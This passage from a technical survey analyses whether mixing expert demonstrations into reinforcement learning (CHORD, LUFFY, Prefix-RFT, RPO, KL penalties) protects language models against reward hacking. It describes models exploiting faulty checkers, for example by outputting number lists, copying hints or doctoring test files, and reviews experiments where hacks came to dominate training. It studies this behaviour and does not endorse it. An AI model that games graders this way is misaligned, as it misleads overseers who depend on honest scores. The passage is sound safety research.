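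Simple versions of the joint loss have not performed well. Yan and colleagues tested one as a baseline, with seven of the model's own responses and one expert solution for each prompt. It averaged 40.1 percent on six maths benchmarks, against 45.5 percent for reinforcement learning alone. The model copied the expert's wordy style, and its responses grew even longer than the expert's, which slowed training. Zhang and colleagues kept $\mu$ constant at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 in separate runs. The two larger values gave worse results than reinforcement learning alone, and 0.02 made little difference. A weight large enough to counter an exploit may thus reduce accuracy on problems without one, at least when the weight is constant and applies equally to every token.

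### CHORD

Zhang and colleagues designed CHORD to avoid that problem. One version, CHORD-µ, lowers $\mu$ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 training steps of the maths experiment, then keeps it there. In the bus example, the expert solution's weight is about 27 times that of the list at the start, but by the end the list's weight is about six times that of the expert solution. The expert data would therefore compete strongly with an exploit that first appeared early in training, but very little with one that appeared later. Such a schedule might delay hacking without preventing it, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

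They also tried setting the weight from the model's recent success, as $\mu = \max(0, \tau - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average proxy reward and $\tau$ is a threshold. With $\tau = 0.5$, this worked nearly as well as their best method on tool use. It could fail as a safeguard against reward hacking, however, because a successful exploit would raise $\bar r$ above the threshold and switch the expert data off.

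The other version, CHORD-ϕ, keeps $\mu$ fixed, typically at 0.1, and gives each expert token its own weight:

$$L_{\text{SFT-}\phi}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)\log p_t\right], \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

The weight $p_t(1-p_t)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the policy gives the expert's token a probability of one half, and it approaches zero as that probability nears 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues chose it after tracking the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how varied its output is. Unweighted expert data made the entropy jump, which suggested that the data were disrupting the model's existing behaviour. Weighting each token by its probability alone made the entropy collapse, because training mostly reinforced tokens that were already likely.

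On AMC, a set of competition maths problems, CHORD-ϕ scored 62.5 percent and CHORD-µ 60.8. The best run of supervised training followed by reinforcement learning scored 58.4, and reinforcement learning alone scored 52.1. These experiments used 5,000 expert solutions and a separate set of 20,000 problems for reinforcement learning. Because the reinforcement learning problems don't need expert solutions, CHORD is easy to apply when such solutions are scarce. But a prompt with a loophole may then have no expert solution, and any protection against reward hacking would have to carry over from other problems.

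### Expert solutions inside the GRPO group

LUFFY, a method from Yan and colleagues, adds an expert solution to the group of responses that GRPO compares. The model writes seven responses to each prompt, and the expert solution is the eighth. The checker scores all eight, and GRPO computes each one's advantage relative to the whole group. Every training prompt therefore needs its own expert solution.

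The expert solution requires a correction because the policy did not write it. The denominator of GRPO's ratio $w_i$ is the response's probability under the model that generated it, which for an expert solution is the expert model. This reweighting, called *importance sampling*, lets samples from one distribution stand in for samples from another. But the expert's probabilities are often unavailable, and the two models may tokenize the same text differently. Yan and colleagues therefore set the denominator to 1, so the ratio for each expert token is $p_t$, its probability under the policy.

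With that ratio, expert tokens that the policy finds unlikely have almost no influence, although they may be the ones it most needs to learn. LUFFY therefore passes the ratio through a shaping function, $f(p) = p/(p+\gamma)$ with $\gamma = 0.1$. The objective is

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z}\left[\sum_{t} f(p_t)\,A^* + \sum_{i=1}^{7}\sum_{t}\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\right]$$

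where $A^*$ is the advantage of the expert solution, $A_i$ is that of the model's response $i$, and $Z$ is a normalising constant. There is no KL penalty, so the expert solutions are the only outside influence on where the policy goes. The model's own responses keep the weights that ordinary GRPO would give them, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out.

Yan and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. With the faulty checker from the bus example, it gives these advantages:

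| The model's seven responses | Expert solution | Each list | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong answers | +0.875 | none present | −0.125 |
| 1 list, 6 wrong answers | +0.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 6 lists, 1 wrong answer | +0.125 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 7 lists | 0 | 0 | none present |

LUFFY was built for the situation in the top row, where all of the model's own answers are wrong. The model would learn nothing from these failures alone, but when an expert solution is added to the group, the update makes that solution more likely and the wrong answers less likely. Yan and colleagues tested this on a hard set of problems with Llama 3.1 8B, which is weak at mathematics. The model's reward collapsed to zero under ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily under LUFFY.

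A list gets exactly the same advantage as the expert solution, because both earn a reward of 1. If one of the seven responses is a list and the other six are wrong, the expert solution lowers the list's advantage only to +0.75, from the +0.875 it would have if the eighth response were also wrong. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) does divide by the standard deviation in its reproduction of LUFFY, which would give both the list and the expert solution +1.73. When all seven responses are lists, the expert solution has an advantage of zero, so the update no longer moves the model towards it, whereas the joint loss still would.

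Yan and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, their importance-weighted updates converge to a stationary point, where the objective's gradient is zero. The theorem does not guarantee a good solution, because always writing the list is also a stationary point, as the bottom row shows.

### How strongly each method pulls on unlikely tokens

The methods differ most in how they treat an expert token that the policy has almost stopped producing. Each update changes the logarithm of a token's probability in proportion to some weight. For the plain SFT loss, this weight is always 1. For CHORD-ϕ it is $p(1-p)$, for the group method without shaping it is $p$, and for LUFFY, which differentiates through the shaping function, it works out as $\gamma p/(p+\gamma)^2$. The table leaves out the multiplication by $\mu$ or by the advantage:

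| Policy's probability for the expert's token | Plain SFT loss | CHORD-ϕ | Expert in group, no shaping | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

LUFFY gives each expert token a weight of at most 0.25. The model's own tokens start with a weight of 1, so when a list and an expert solution have the same advantage, each token of the list initially counts at least four times as much as each token of the expert solution. The shaping function does give moderately unlikely tokens more weight than they would otherwise have. Without it, the group method averaged 44.4 percent on the six benchmarks, slightly below reinforcement learning alone. Shaping raised the average to 47.8 percent, and removing the clipping from the model's own responses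 raised it to 50.1 percent.

The bottom row matters most for reward hacking. If training has made the policy nearly certain to start with "1, 2, 3", the word that opens the expert solution may have a probability of one in 10,000. The plain SFT loss still trains that word at full strength, while CHORD-ϕ and LUFFY hardly train it at all. Both methods would still train later words, which may remain likely after the honest opening, but the policy would seldom write that opening. The formulas therefore suggest, though neither paper tests this, that both methods are better at keeping honest solutions available than at restoring them after an exploit has taken over.

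### Expert openings that the model completes

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, used only the beginning of each expert solution. Their method, Prefix-RFT, cuts the solution at some point and lets the policy write the rest. The combined response is grouped with seven that the policy wrote alone, and GRPO compares all eight as usual. The expert solutions are the same DeepSeek-R1 solutions that Yan and colleagues used.

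The opening covers a random share of the expert solution, which is 95 percent at the start of training. Over 500 steps, the lower end of the range falls to 5 percent while the upper end stays at 95, so the policy has to write more of the solution itself on average. Huang and colleagues apply the same ratio to expert tokens as to the policy's own tokens. This ratio starts at 1, so it does not weaken the updates on unlikely tokens. To stop the expert data from dominating, they train on only the 20 percent of expert tokens where the policy is most uncertain what to write next. When they trained on 80 percent instead, the model quickly began to copy the length of the expert's responses. Training on a random 20 percent only delayed this.

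The advantage applies to the whole combined response, so whether the update reinforces the expert's opening depends on what the policy adds. In the bus example, the opening might say that 17 minutes pass before eight o'clock. If the policy adds 22 and answers 39 while most of its other responses fail, the update reinforces both parts. If the policy continues to a wrong answer while its other responses pass, the update makes the selected tokens of the expert's opening less likely. If the policy follows the opening with a list of numbers, the faulty checker accepts the response, and the update reinforces the exploit along with the honest reasoning before it. Such a response would resemble the misleading chains of thought that Golechha and colleagues observed.

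Prefix-RFT averaged 51.8 percent on the six maths benchmarks, a little above LUFFY. It also needed few expert solutions. With a smaller model, cutting them from about 45,000 to 450 lowered the average from 41.0 to 37.6 percent, still well above the 30.0 percent from reinforcement learning alone. As training went on, the responses with expert openings lost most of their lead in reward over the rest, so the advantage that reinforced those openings also shrank. Huang and colleagues regard this as a smooth shift from imitation to exploration. The lead would also shrink if the model's unaided responses were earning reward by exploiting a faulty checker.

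### What the experiments measured

None of the main experiments in these papers measures reward hacking. They report accuracy, training reward, response length, entropy and computing cost, mostly on maths problems where a program compares the final answer with a known one. Yan and colleagues write that this kind of reward largely avoids the risk of hacking. Huang and colleagues chose maths partly because its checkers are reliable, unlike human preference tasks, where they note that reward hacking is a problem. Zhang and colleagues restricted their maths problems to those with whole-number answers so that the checks would be precise. (Yan and colleagues do use the word "hacking" once, for the tendency of the unshaped group method to reinforce expert tokens that the policy already finds likely. That is a different problem.)

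These choices were sensible for studying reasoning, but they leave little reward hacking for a safeguard to prevent. If the model can't find a loophole in the checker, a low hacking rate is not evidence of whether expert data prevent hacking. The model can also reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning or a lucky guess, which the accuracy figures would not reveal.

Zhang and colleagues ran one experiment with a less reliable reward, training a model on medical questions with another language model as the judge. CHORD-ϕ scored 81.3 on the test questions, against 76.8 for reinforcement learning alone. Its answers were also about 65 percent longer than those from reinforcement learning alone and twice as long as the expert's. Judges can favour long answers, so some of the gain may come from length rather than better medical content. The paper reports no second judge or doctors' ratings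 to check this.

The closest thing to evidence of protection is a comparison of writing styles. Yan and colleagues gave three trained models 1,000 new problems and used BLEU, a score for overlapping wording, to measure how closely their responses matched DeepSeek-R1's. Supervised training alone scored 57.5, reinforcement learning alone scored 8.8, and LUFFY, which mixes expert data into reinforcement learning, scored 44.8. The expert data therefore kept the policy much closer to the expert. But a response can share most of an expert's wording and still end in an exploit.

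### Two software bugs and the corrected baselines

Another argument for mixing in expert data was that it gives higher accuracy than supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues showed that much of the published evidence for this came from faulty baselines. Two bugs in common training software had made the supervised models worse than they should have been, and several papers had followed Yan and colleagues' supervised training setup or copied their baseline scores.

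The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, training software splits a batch of examples into smaller pieces, calculates how the parameters should change for each piece, and adds up the results before updating the parameters. When DeepSpeed kept part of this work in the computer's main memory instead of on the graphics processor, it used only the result for the first piece and silently discarded the rest. The bug dated from September 2024.

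The other bug was in OpenRLHF, a training framework, which averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results without weighting them by token count. If one piece has 100 response tokens and another has 900, each token in the smaller piece counts nine times as much. Fixing this bug alone raised the supervised model's average score across six benchmarks from 48.3 to 49.1 percent. Fixing only the DeepSpeed bug raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. An independent implementation without either bug scored 53.8.

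The mixed methods ran on different software that did not use DeepSpeed, so its bug weakened only the baselines. With a correct supervised stage, the ranking reversed:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six maths benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B, five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning, as Yan and colleagues reported it | 48.2 | not reported |
| LUFFY | 50.1 reported, 46.3 when rerun | 14.4 |
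| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 |
| Best published mixed method in the comparison | 53.2 | 21.5 |
| SFT alone, corrected | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning, corrected | 57.0 | 43.7 |

For Llama, supervised training alone beat every mixed method by more than 12 points. Limozin and colleagues explain that a model with little mathematical knowledge earns almost no reward at first, so a mixed method has to teach the basics while most of its training signal is uninformative. With only 50 steps of reinforcement learning, the standard recipe reached 55.6 percent on the Qwen model using a little over half of LUFFY's computing. One mixed method, SRFT, still led on three tests outside maths, with 62.5 percent against 59.9.

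These results leave the claim that mixing beats the standard recipe on maths benchmarks unsupported, but they do not show that mixing is useless. The comparison covers two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and each rerun of LUFFY was a single run. The mixed methods also started from pretrained models, because their designers meant them to replace the separate supervised stage. Limozin and colleagues did not try mixing expert data into reinforcement learning after a correct supervised stage, and acknowledge that this could bring further gains.

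They did not retest CHORD either, but named it among the methods whose baselines may need checking. Zhang and colleagues used LLaMA-Factory for supervised training, which had the averaging bug and, in some configurations, was also exposed to the DeepSpeed bug. CHORD's lead of about four points on AMC over supervised training followed by reinforcement learning remains uncertain until someone repeats the comparison.

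The correction concerns accuracy, so it is not evidence about hacking, but it does affect what a developer would give up for protection. Replacing the supervised stage with one of these mixed methods would probably lower accuracy on maths, whatever its effect on hacking. Keeping that stage and adding expert data to the reinforcement learning afterwards would avoid this loss, provided the addition itself did not lower accuracy. None of these experiments tried that combination with a reward that the model could exploit.

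## What theory says about expert data as a safeguard

A joint loss pulls the policy towards expert solutions while a faulty reward pulls it towards an exploit, and a small calculation shows where the policy settles. The calculation is an illustration and not a published result. On a single prompt, the policy has only two possible responses, honest work and a hack. The hack earns $D$ more proxy reward on average than honest work, and the expert data contain only honest work. If $p$ is the probability of the hack, training maximises

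$$pD + w\log(1-p)$$

The first term is the extra reward from hacking. The honest response has probability $1-p$, so the second term is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, multiplied by a weight $w$. A joint loss with mixing weight $\mu$ corresponds to $w = \mu/(1-\mu)$.

Raising $p$ slightly gains $D$ per unit of probability and costs $w/(1-p)$. The two balance at

$$p = 1 - \frac{w}{D} \quad\text{if } w < D, \qquad p = 0 \quad\text{otherwise}$$

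If the hack always passes the tests and honest work passes half the time, the reward gap $D$ is 0.5. With a weight of 0.1, the policy still hacks with probability 0.8, while a weight of 0.5 removes the hack. Any positive weight makes hacking rarer than it would otherwise become, but preventing it requires a weight of at least $D$.

The weight also affects how quickly hacking spreads. Under plain gradient ascent, a rare hack initially grows at a speed proportional to $D - w$. If $D = 0.5$, a weight of 0.1 reduces that speed to 80 percent of what it would be at a weight of zero, and a weight of 0.4 reduces it to 20 percent. Developers who stop training early could therefore see almost no hacking at a weight that would allow plenty of it with longer training.

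GRPO needs a larger weight because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. When nearly all responses are honest and half of them pass, that standard deviation is 0.5, so the effective gap is 1. Keeping a rare hack from growing then requires a $w$ of at least 1, or a $\mu$ of at least 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' models did worse at maths with some settings, including a constant $\mu$ of 0.5, than with reinforcement learning alone.

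The result also depends on using the plain SFT loss, whose push toward the honest response does not weaken as that response becomes rare. If the honest response is a single token, CHORD-ϕ multiplies this loss by $p(1-p)$. With that factor, the hack takes over completely at any weight below $D$, and a weight of $2D$ still leaves $p$ at 0.5.

Expert data can also help by teaching the task. If it raises the success rate of honest attempts to 80 percent, $D$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and a weight of 0.1 leaves $p$ at 0.5 instead of 0.8. At a success rate of 95 percent, $D$ is 0.05, which is below the weight, and the hack disappears. This only works on problems the model can learn to solve. Where honest attempts almost always fail, as on the hard problems that Golechha and colleagues selected, $D$ stays near 1.

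### Comparison with a KL penalty

A KL penalty of strength $b$ replaces the SFT term with a charge for moving away from the starting policy. If that policy hacks with probability $p_0$, the best trade-off is

$$p = \frac{p_0\,e^{D/b}}{1 - p_0 + p_0\,e^{D/b}}$$

The table gives the final hacking probability for $D = 0.5$ and a starting probability of 0.001. The two strengths multiply different quantities, so the same number in the first column can reduce accuracy by different amounts.

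| Strength ($w$ or $b$) | With the SFT term | With the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.003 |

The KL penalty works much better than the SFT term at 0.1 and 0.2, because it keeps the policy close to the starting policy, which rarely hacks. But the outcome is very sensitive to the penalty's strength. Halving $b$ from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the policy from hacking about one time in eight to hacking almost always. At 0.02, where most of the models in Golechha and colleagues' coding experiments still learned to hack, the formula gives a hacking probability of almost 1. The penalty also can't push hacking below its starting rate, whereas the SFT term can remove a hack that the starting policy already uses.

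### Prompts without an expert solution

So far the example has had only one prompt, and the expert data have covered it. Suppose instead that there are many prompts and the expert data cover 90 percent of them, with a weight large enough to remove the hack there. Suppose also that learning on one prompt has no effect on any other. The policy then never hacks on the covered prompts and always hacks on the rest, so its overall hacking rate is 10 percent, and a larger weight would not reduce it.

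A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so honest behavior may spread from prompts covered by expert data to uncovered ones, but hacking may also spread in the other direction. The two-response model can't show which effect is stronger. The KL penalty has an advantage because it needs no expert solutions and applies to every prompt used in reinforcement learning.

### An SFT loss as protection against an uncertain reward

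One theorem that does deal with incomplete data concerns learned reward models. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) observe that a reward model trained on a limited number of human comparisons can be badly wrong about responses unlike those in its training data. A policy that maximises the model's rating may drift towards these wrongly rated responses. Liu and colleagues call this overoptimisation and treat it as the same problem as reward hacking.

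Their remedy is to train the policy against a pessimistic reward model, chosen afresh for each candidate policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r}\ \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big] - \eta\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + L_{\text{pref}}(r)\Big\}$$

The response $y$ comes from the policy $\pi$, and $y'$ comes from a fixed baseline policy. $L_{\text{pref}}(r)$ measures how badly the reward model $r$ predicts the human comparisons, and $\eta$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The inner minimisation finds a reward model that fits the comparisons well but rates the policy's responses low relative to the baseline's. If the comparisons give little support for a response's high rating, some other reward model will fit them almost as well and rate that response much lower, so the policy gains little by choosing it. A response that people clearly preferred keeps its rating,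 because a reward model that rated it lower would fit the comparisons worse.

Searching over all reward models for every policy would be impractical, so Liu and colleagues simplified the problem. Under certain conditions on the set of reward models, the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference. Once a reward model $r$ is fixed, the best policy has a known formula:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)}$$

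where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z_r(x)$$

For this policy, the average reward minus the KL penalty equals $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. Subtracting the reward of the baseline response $y'$ cancels that term and leaves $-\beta\log\pi_r(y'\mid x)$, plus a constant that training can't change. This is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses. The same substitution turns $L_{\text{pref}}$ into the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The combined objective, which Liu and colleagues call Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), is

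$$L_{\text{RPO}}(\theta) = \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big] + L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)$$

In practice, they use the preferred response in each comparison as $y'$.

Liu and colleagues give a small example with three possible responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has zero probability, however the rest is divided between a and c, so DPO may give half the probability to c, the worthless response. Adding the SFT term, which favours a directly, moves all the probability to a. DPO already includes a form of KL regularisation, but Liu and colleagues point out that its coefficient only rescales the update from each comparison, while the SFT term changes the update's direction.

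### The coverage condition

Their main theorem compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi$ that the data cover. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4K}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

$J$ is the average true reward, $N$ is the number of comparisons and $R$ is the largest possible reward. $K$ is the average KL divergence of $\pi$ from the reference model, and $\iota$ grows slowly with the complexity of the set of reward models and with the confidence required. With $\iota$ fixed, four times as many comparisons halve the bound. But the factor $(1+e^R)^2$ grows quickly with $R$, from about 14 if rewards run from 0 to 1 to about 22,000 if they run from 0 to 5, so the theorem is more useful for showing what the loss in quality depends on than for predicting its size.

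The coefficient $C$ expresses coverage. Let $\Delta_r$ be the error that a reward model $r$ makes about the difference in reward between two responses. Then

$$C = \sup_r \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\text{base}}[\Delta_r]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\Delta_r^2]}}$$

or zero if that is negative. $C$ is large if some reward model can be nearly right on the comparisons yet badly wrong about the responses of $\pi$. If the data do not restrict those errors at all, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee is empty. The data must cover the good policy that serves as the standard, but they needn't include the exploits. That is encouraging for expert data, given that some loopholes go unnoticed.

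The training prompts must also cover the prompts seen in use. Liu and colleagues extend the result to new prompts by multiplying the bound by the largest ratio between a prompt's frequency in use and its frequency in training. If one kind of prompt is ten times as common in use as in training, the bound is at least ten times as large. There is no bound when prompts seen in use never occurred in training.

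### How RPO performed

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two series of chat models with about 7 billion parameters, with $\eta = 0.005$. On 150 test prompts for each series, GPT-4 chose RPO's answers over DPO's 56 percent of the time in the first series and 54 percent in the second, differences small enough to be chance. On MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 grades out of 10, RPO scored 7.38 against 7.28 for DPO in the first series and 7.92 against 7.69 in the second. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for answer length, RPO's win rate was about two points higher than DPO's in the first series and almost the same in the second.

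Their direct evidence of less overoptimisation is that the preferred responses lost much less probability during training than under DPO. But the SFT term raises the probability of those same responses, so this result confirms that the term works as designed without showing that exploitation fell. The experiments didn't measure the use of a known loophole or a true reward separate from GPT-4's opinion.

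### Why the theorem does not cover a faulty test suite

The theorem assumes that the comparisons reflect the true reward, apart from random disagreement. Any error in the reward model then comes from having too few comparisons, and more of them would correct it. But a test suite that accepts doctored test files makes the same mistake every time, so more comparisons from it would not help. The "true" reward in the theorem would be the suite's own score, and the theorem would guarantee only that the policy scores well on the suite, even if it does so by tampering with the test files.

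The setting also differs, because Liu and colleagues train on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas in online reinforcement learning the model keeps writing new responses and the grader keeps rewarding them. In their theorem, the weight on the SFT term can shrink as comparisons accumulate, because there is less uncertainty to guard against. With a faulty grader that never changes, the weight would have to stay above the reward gap throughout training, as in the two-response model. The baseline responses in RPO are also only the better of two candidates, so they may fall well short of expert work.

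The result therefore supports adding an SFT loss when the risk comes from gaps in what the reward model has learned, but it does not extend to a grader with a stable loophole, which is the usual case in RLVR.

### Rare responses with enormous rewards

For some reward errors, staying close to a trusted policy gives no protection. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. When the heavy tail comes from the error and the true reward is light-tailed, the true reward of such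 policies approaches a level no higher than the starting policy's.

In this construction, the new policy behaves almost exactly like the starting policy, but a small fraction of the time it gives a response with an extreme reward. Suppose the starting policy's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. If the new policy gives responses with rewards above 1,000 with a total probability of one in 1,000, its average reward rises by about 1.5, and its divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.013. With a threshold of one million and a probability of one in a million, the average reward rises by about the same amount, but the divergence is only about 0.00003. If large rewards instead become rare exponentially fast, with probability $e^{-t}$, the divergence is about 1 at either threshold.

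Kwa and colleagues analysed KL penalties, but the construction also works against an SFT loss. Moving one thousandth of the policy's probability to extreme responses lowers the probability of each expert solution by 0.1 percent, which raises the SFT loss by only about 0.001. The increase is small because an SFT loss depends on how often the policy departs from the expert, and here it rarely does.

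There are several reasons not to expect this failure in most current training. The proof shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to move far from the starting policy than to settle on one of them. The two open reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed rewards, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would get an extreme rating from one of these models. Producing the best text from that search in 1 percent of outputs would have raised the reward by only about 0.02, for a divergence of 13.35.

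This failure cannot happen when the reward is bounded, as it is with pass/fail tests. Ordinary hacking is still possible. In the two-response model, a reward gap of only 0.5 raised the hacking probability to 0.96.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They doubt that the errors are independent in practice. In one of their counterexamples, the reward model makes large errors only on responses of middling quality. Selecting for very high ratings then yields middling responses, even though the errors are light-tailed and average out to zero. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why experiments with learned reward models have found that the true reward falls as optimisation continues.

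### Imitating an expert and acting as the expert would

Developers who use a KL penalty to keep a policy near an expert rarely have the expert's actual probabilities, so they use a model trained to imitate the expert instead. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines this substitution for a Bayesian imitator, which averages over many hypotheses about how the expert behaves. Unless such an imitator has ruled out an action, it must give that action some probability, even if the expert would never take it.

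In the two-response model, this uncertainty can decide the outcome. Suppose the expert would hack with probability one in a billion, but an imitator with limited data estimates that probability as one in 1,000. With a reward gap of 0.5 and a KL penalty of strength 0.05, anchoring the policy to the expert keeps the probability of hacking to about 0.00002. Anchoring it to the imitator raises the probability to 0.96, so the policy behaves nothing like the expert even though it stays as close to the imitator as the penalty requires.

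The paper summarises ordinary KL regularisation as the rule "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". It recommends a stricter rule, "Don't do anything I might never do", based on a pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed in 2022. Under the stricter rule, a policy avoids an action if even one account of the expert's behaviour that fits the data excludes it. The paper proves that, with a sufficiently cautious setting, a penalty based on the pessimistic imitator constrains the policy at least as strongly as one based on the expert.

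The downside is that the pessimistic imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1. In an extreme case, it gives every action zero probability, and no policy can stay near it. In such situations, the system asks a person for help, which the paper describes as something that may be a significant drawback.

The argument is about KL penalties, but it is also relevant to expert data when a prompt has no expert solution. For such a prompt, supervised training provides only a guess about what the expert would do, and a response that is plausible under that guess can still be one the expert would never write. More expert solutions would improve the guess mainly for prompts similar to those they cover.

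### When a fixed grader makes hacking grow

The analysis closest to RLVR is recent. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied a grader that accepts every correct response but also accepts some wrong ones, which they count as hacks. Write $a$ for the share of all responses that the grader accepts and $h$ for the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The share of correct responses is then $a(1-h)$. Training raises the proxy reward while lowering correctness when

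$$a\,\dot h > (1-h)\,\dot a$$

where a dot means the rate of change. For example, if acceptance rises from 80 to 90 percent while the hacked share rises from 30 to 40 percent, correctness falls from 56 to 54 percent. If the hacked share had risen only to 35 percent, correctness would have increased to 58.5 percent, so growth in the hacked share alone is not enough.

Moya and colleagues also derived when the hacked share grows. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the model's parameters must move to raise, as fast as possible, the log-probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses respectively. Under exact gradient ascent, the hacked share grows if and only if

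$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative and increases with the hacked share, so hacking tends to reinforce itself. The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also moves the model from correct responses towards hacks, and negative if it moves the model away from hacks.

In the simplest case, with one response of each kind and separate parameters for each, the share of hacks grows exactly when hacks are already more common than correct responses. Expert data used before reinforcement learning could then decide the outcome by making correct responses more common than hacks at the start. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' proof that an easy action wins from any starting point, because their harder action sometimes failed to earn its reward, whereas here correct responses and hacks always earn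 the same reward. In the two-response model, a head start for correct responses can be decisive if $D$ is zero, but it only delays the hack if $D$ is positive and nothing else opposes the hack.

Simulations with more responses, still using exact gradients, showed a similar dependence on the starting mix. Two thirds of responses were accepted at the start. When hacks made up 10 percent of those accepted responses, correctness rose throughout. At 30 percent it rose and then fell, and at 50 percent it fell throughout. With the hacked share fixed at 30 percent, changing only the features of the rejected responses could also make correctness fall early, fall late or keep rising.

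### Information that the grader cannot supply

Moya and colleagues proved that no adjustment to training can be guaranteed to suppress hacks without expert data or other outside information. However the accepted responses are divided into correct ones and hacks, swapping the two labels leaves the grader's scores unchanged, so training proceeds identically. An adjustment that makes hacks rarer under the original labels therefore makes correct responses rarer under the swapped ones.

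A KL penalty with a fixed reference model limits how far the hacking probability can move, but often only weakly. If training starts at the reference model with 70 percent of responses accepted, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 gives a limit above 1, which has no effect because a probability can't change by more than 1. A coefficient of 10 would keep the hacking probability within about 0.12 of its starting value.

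Each expert solution identifies a response as correct, and this outside information rules out some of the swapped labellings. The impossibility proof therefore does not rule out expert data as a safeguard. That does not establish that a particular mixture works, and expert solutions do not identify which of the other accepted responses are wrong.

### GRPO after two mixtures of demonstrations

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task with a deliberate loophole. Each prompt gives six digits and a table that maps each digit to a pair of digits, so the correct answer has 12 digits. The grader checks only the last two. Each prompt also includes a 12-digit hint with the last two digits correct and at least one mistake in the first ten, so a model can pass by copying the hint.

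Before reinforcement learning, the researchers finished the model's supervised training with a mixture of demonstrations showing correct solutions, copied hints, and answers that the grader rejects because their last digit is wrong. The proportions were 30/30/40 for one starting model and 40/40/20 for the other. The researchers then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with no KL penalty, five times from each starting model. The table gives average percentages of all responses to 32 test prompts. It includes runs in which the researchers audited every accepted response and used the results to correct the updates.

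| Demonstrations (correct/hack/rejected) | Stage | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30/30/40 | After supervised training | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| 30/30/40 | After GRPO | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| 30/30/40 | After GRPO with audits | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| 40/40/20 | After supervised training | 80.5 | 31.2 | 49.2 |
| 40/40/20 | After GRPO | 98.8 | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| 40/40/20 | After GRPO with audits | 99.4 | 98.1 | 1.2 |

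Ordinary GRPO almost eliminated correct answers while the proxy reward rose nearly to its maximum. The final mixture had contained as many correct solutions as hacks, and the model could produce both. In both cases, hacks were already more common than correct answers when GRPO began, which is the condition for hacks to increase in the simplest version of the theory.

Final correctness was slightly lower in the second mixture, but this does not show that fewer rejected demonstrations make hacking worse. Moya and colleagues warn that changing the mixture also changes the directions in which the model learns, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting shares. Both mixtures also had the same ratio of correct solutions to hacks, so comparing them can't show what a larger proportion of correct solutions would have done.

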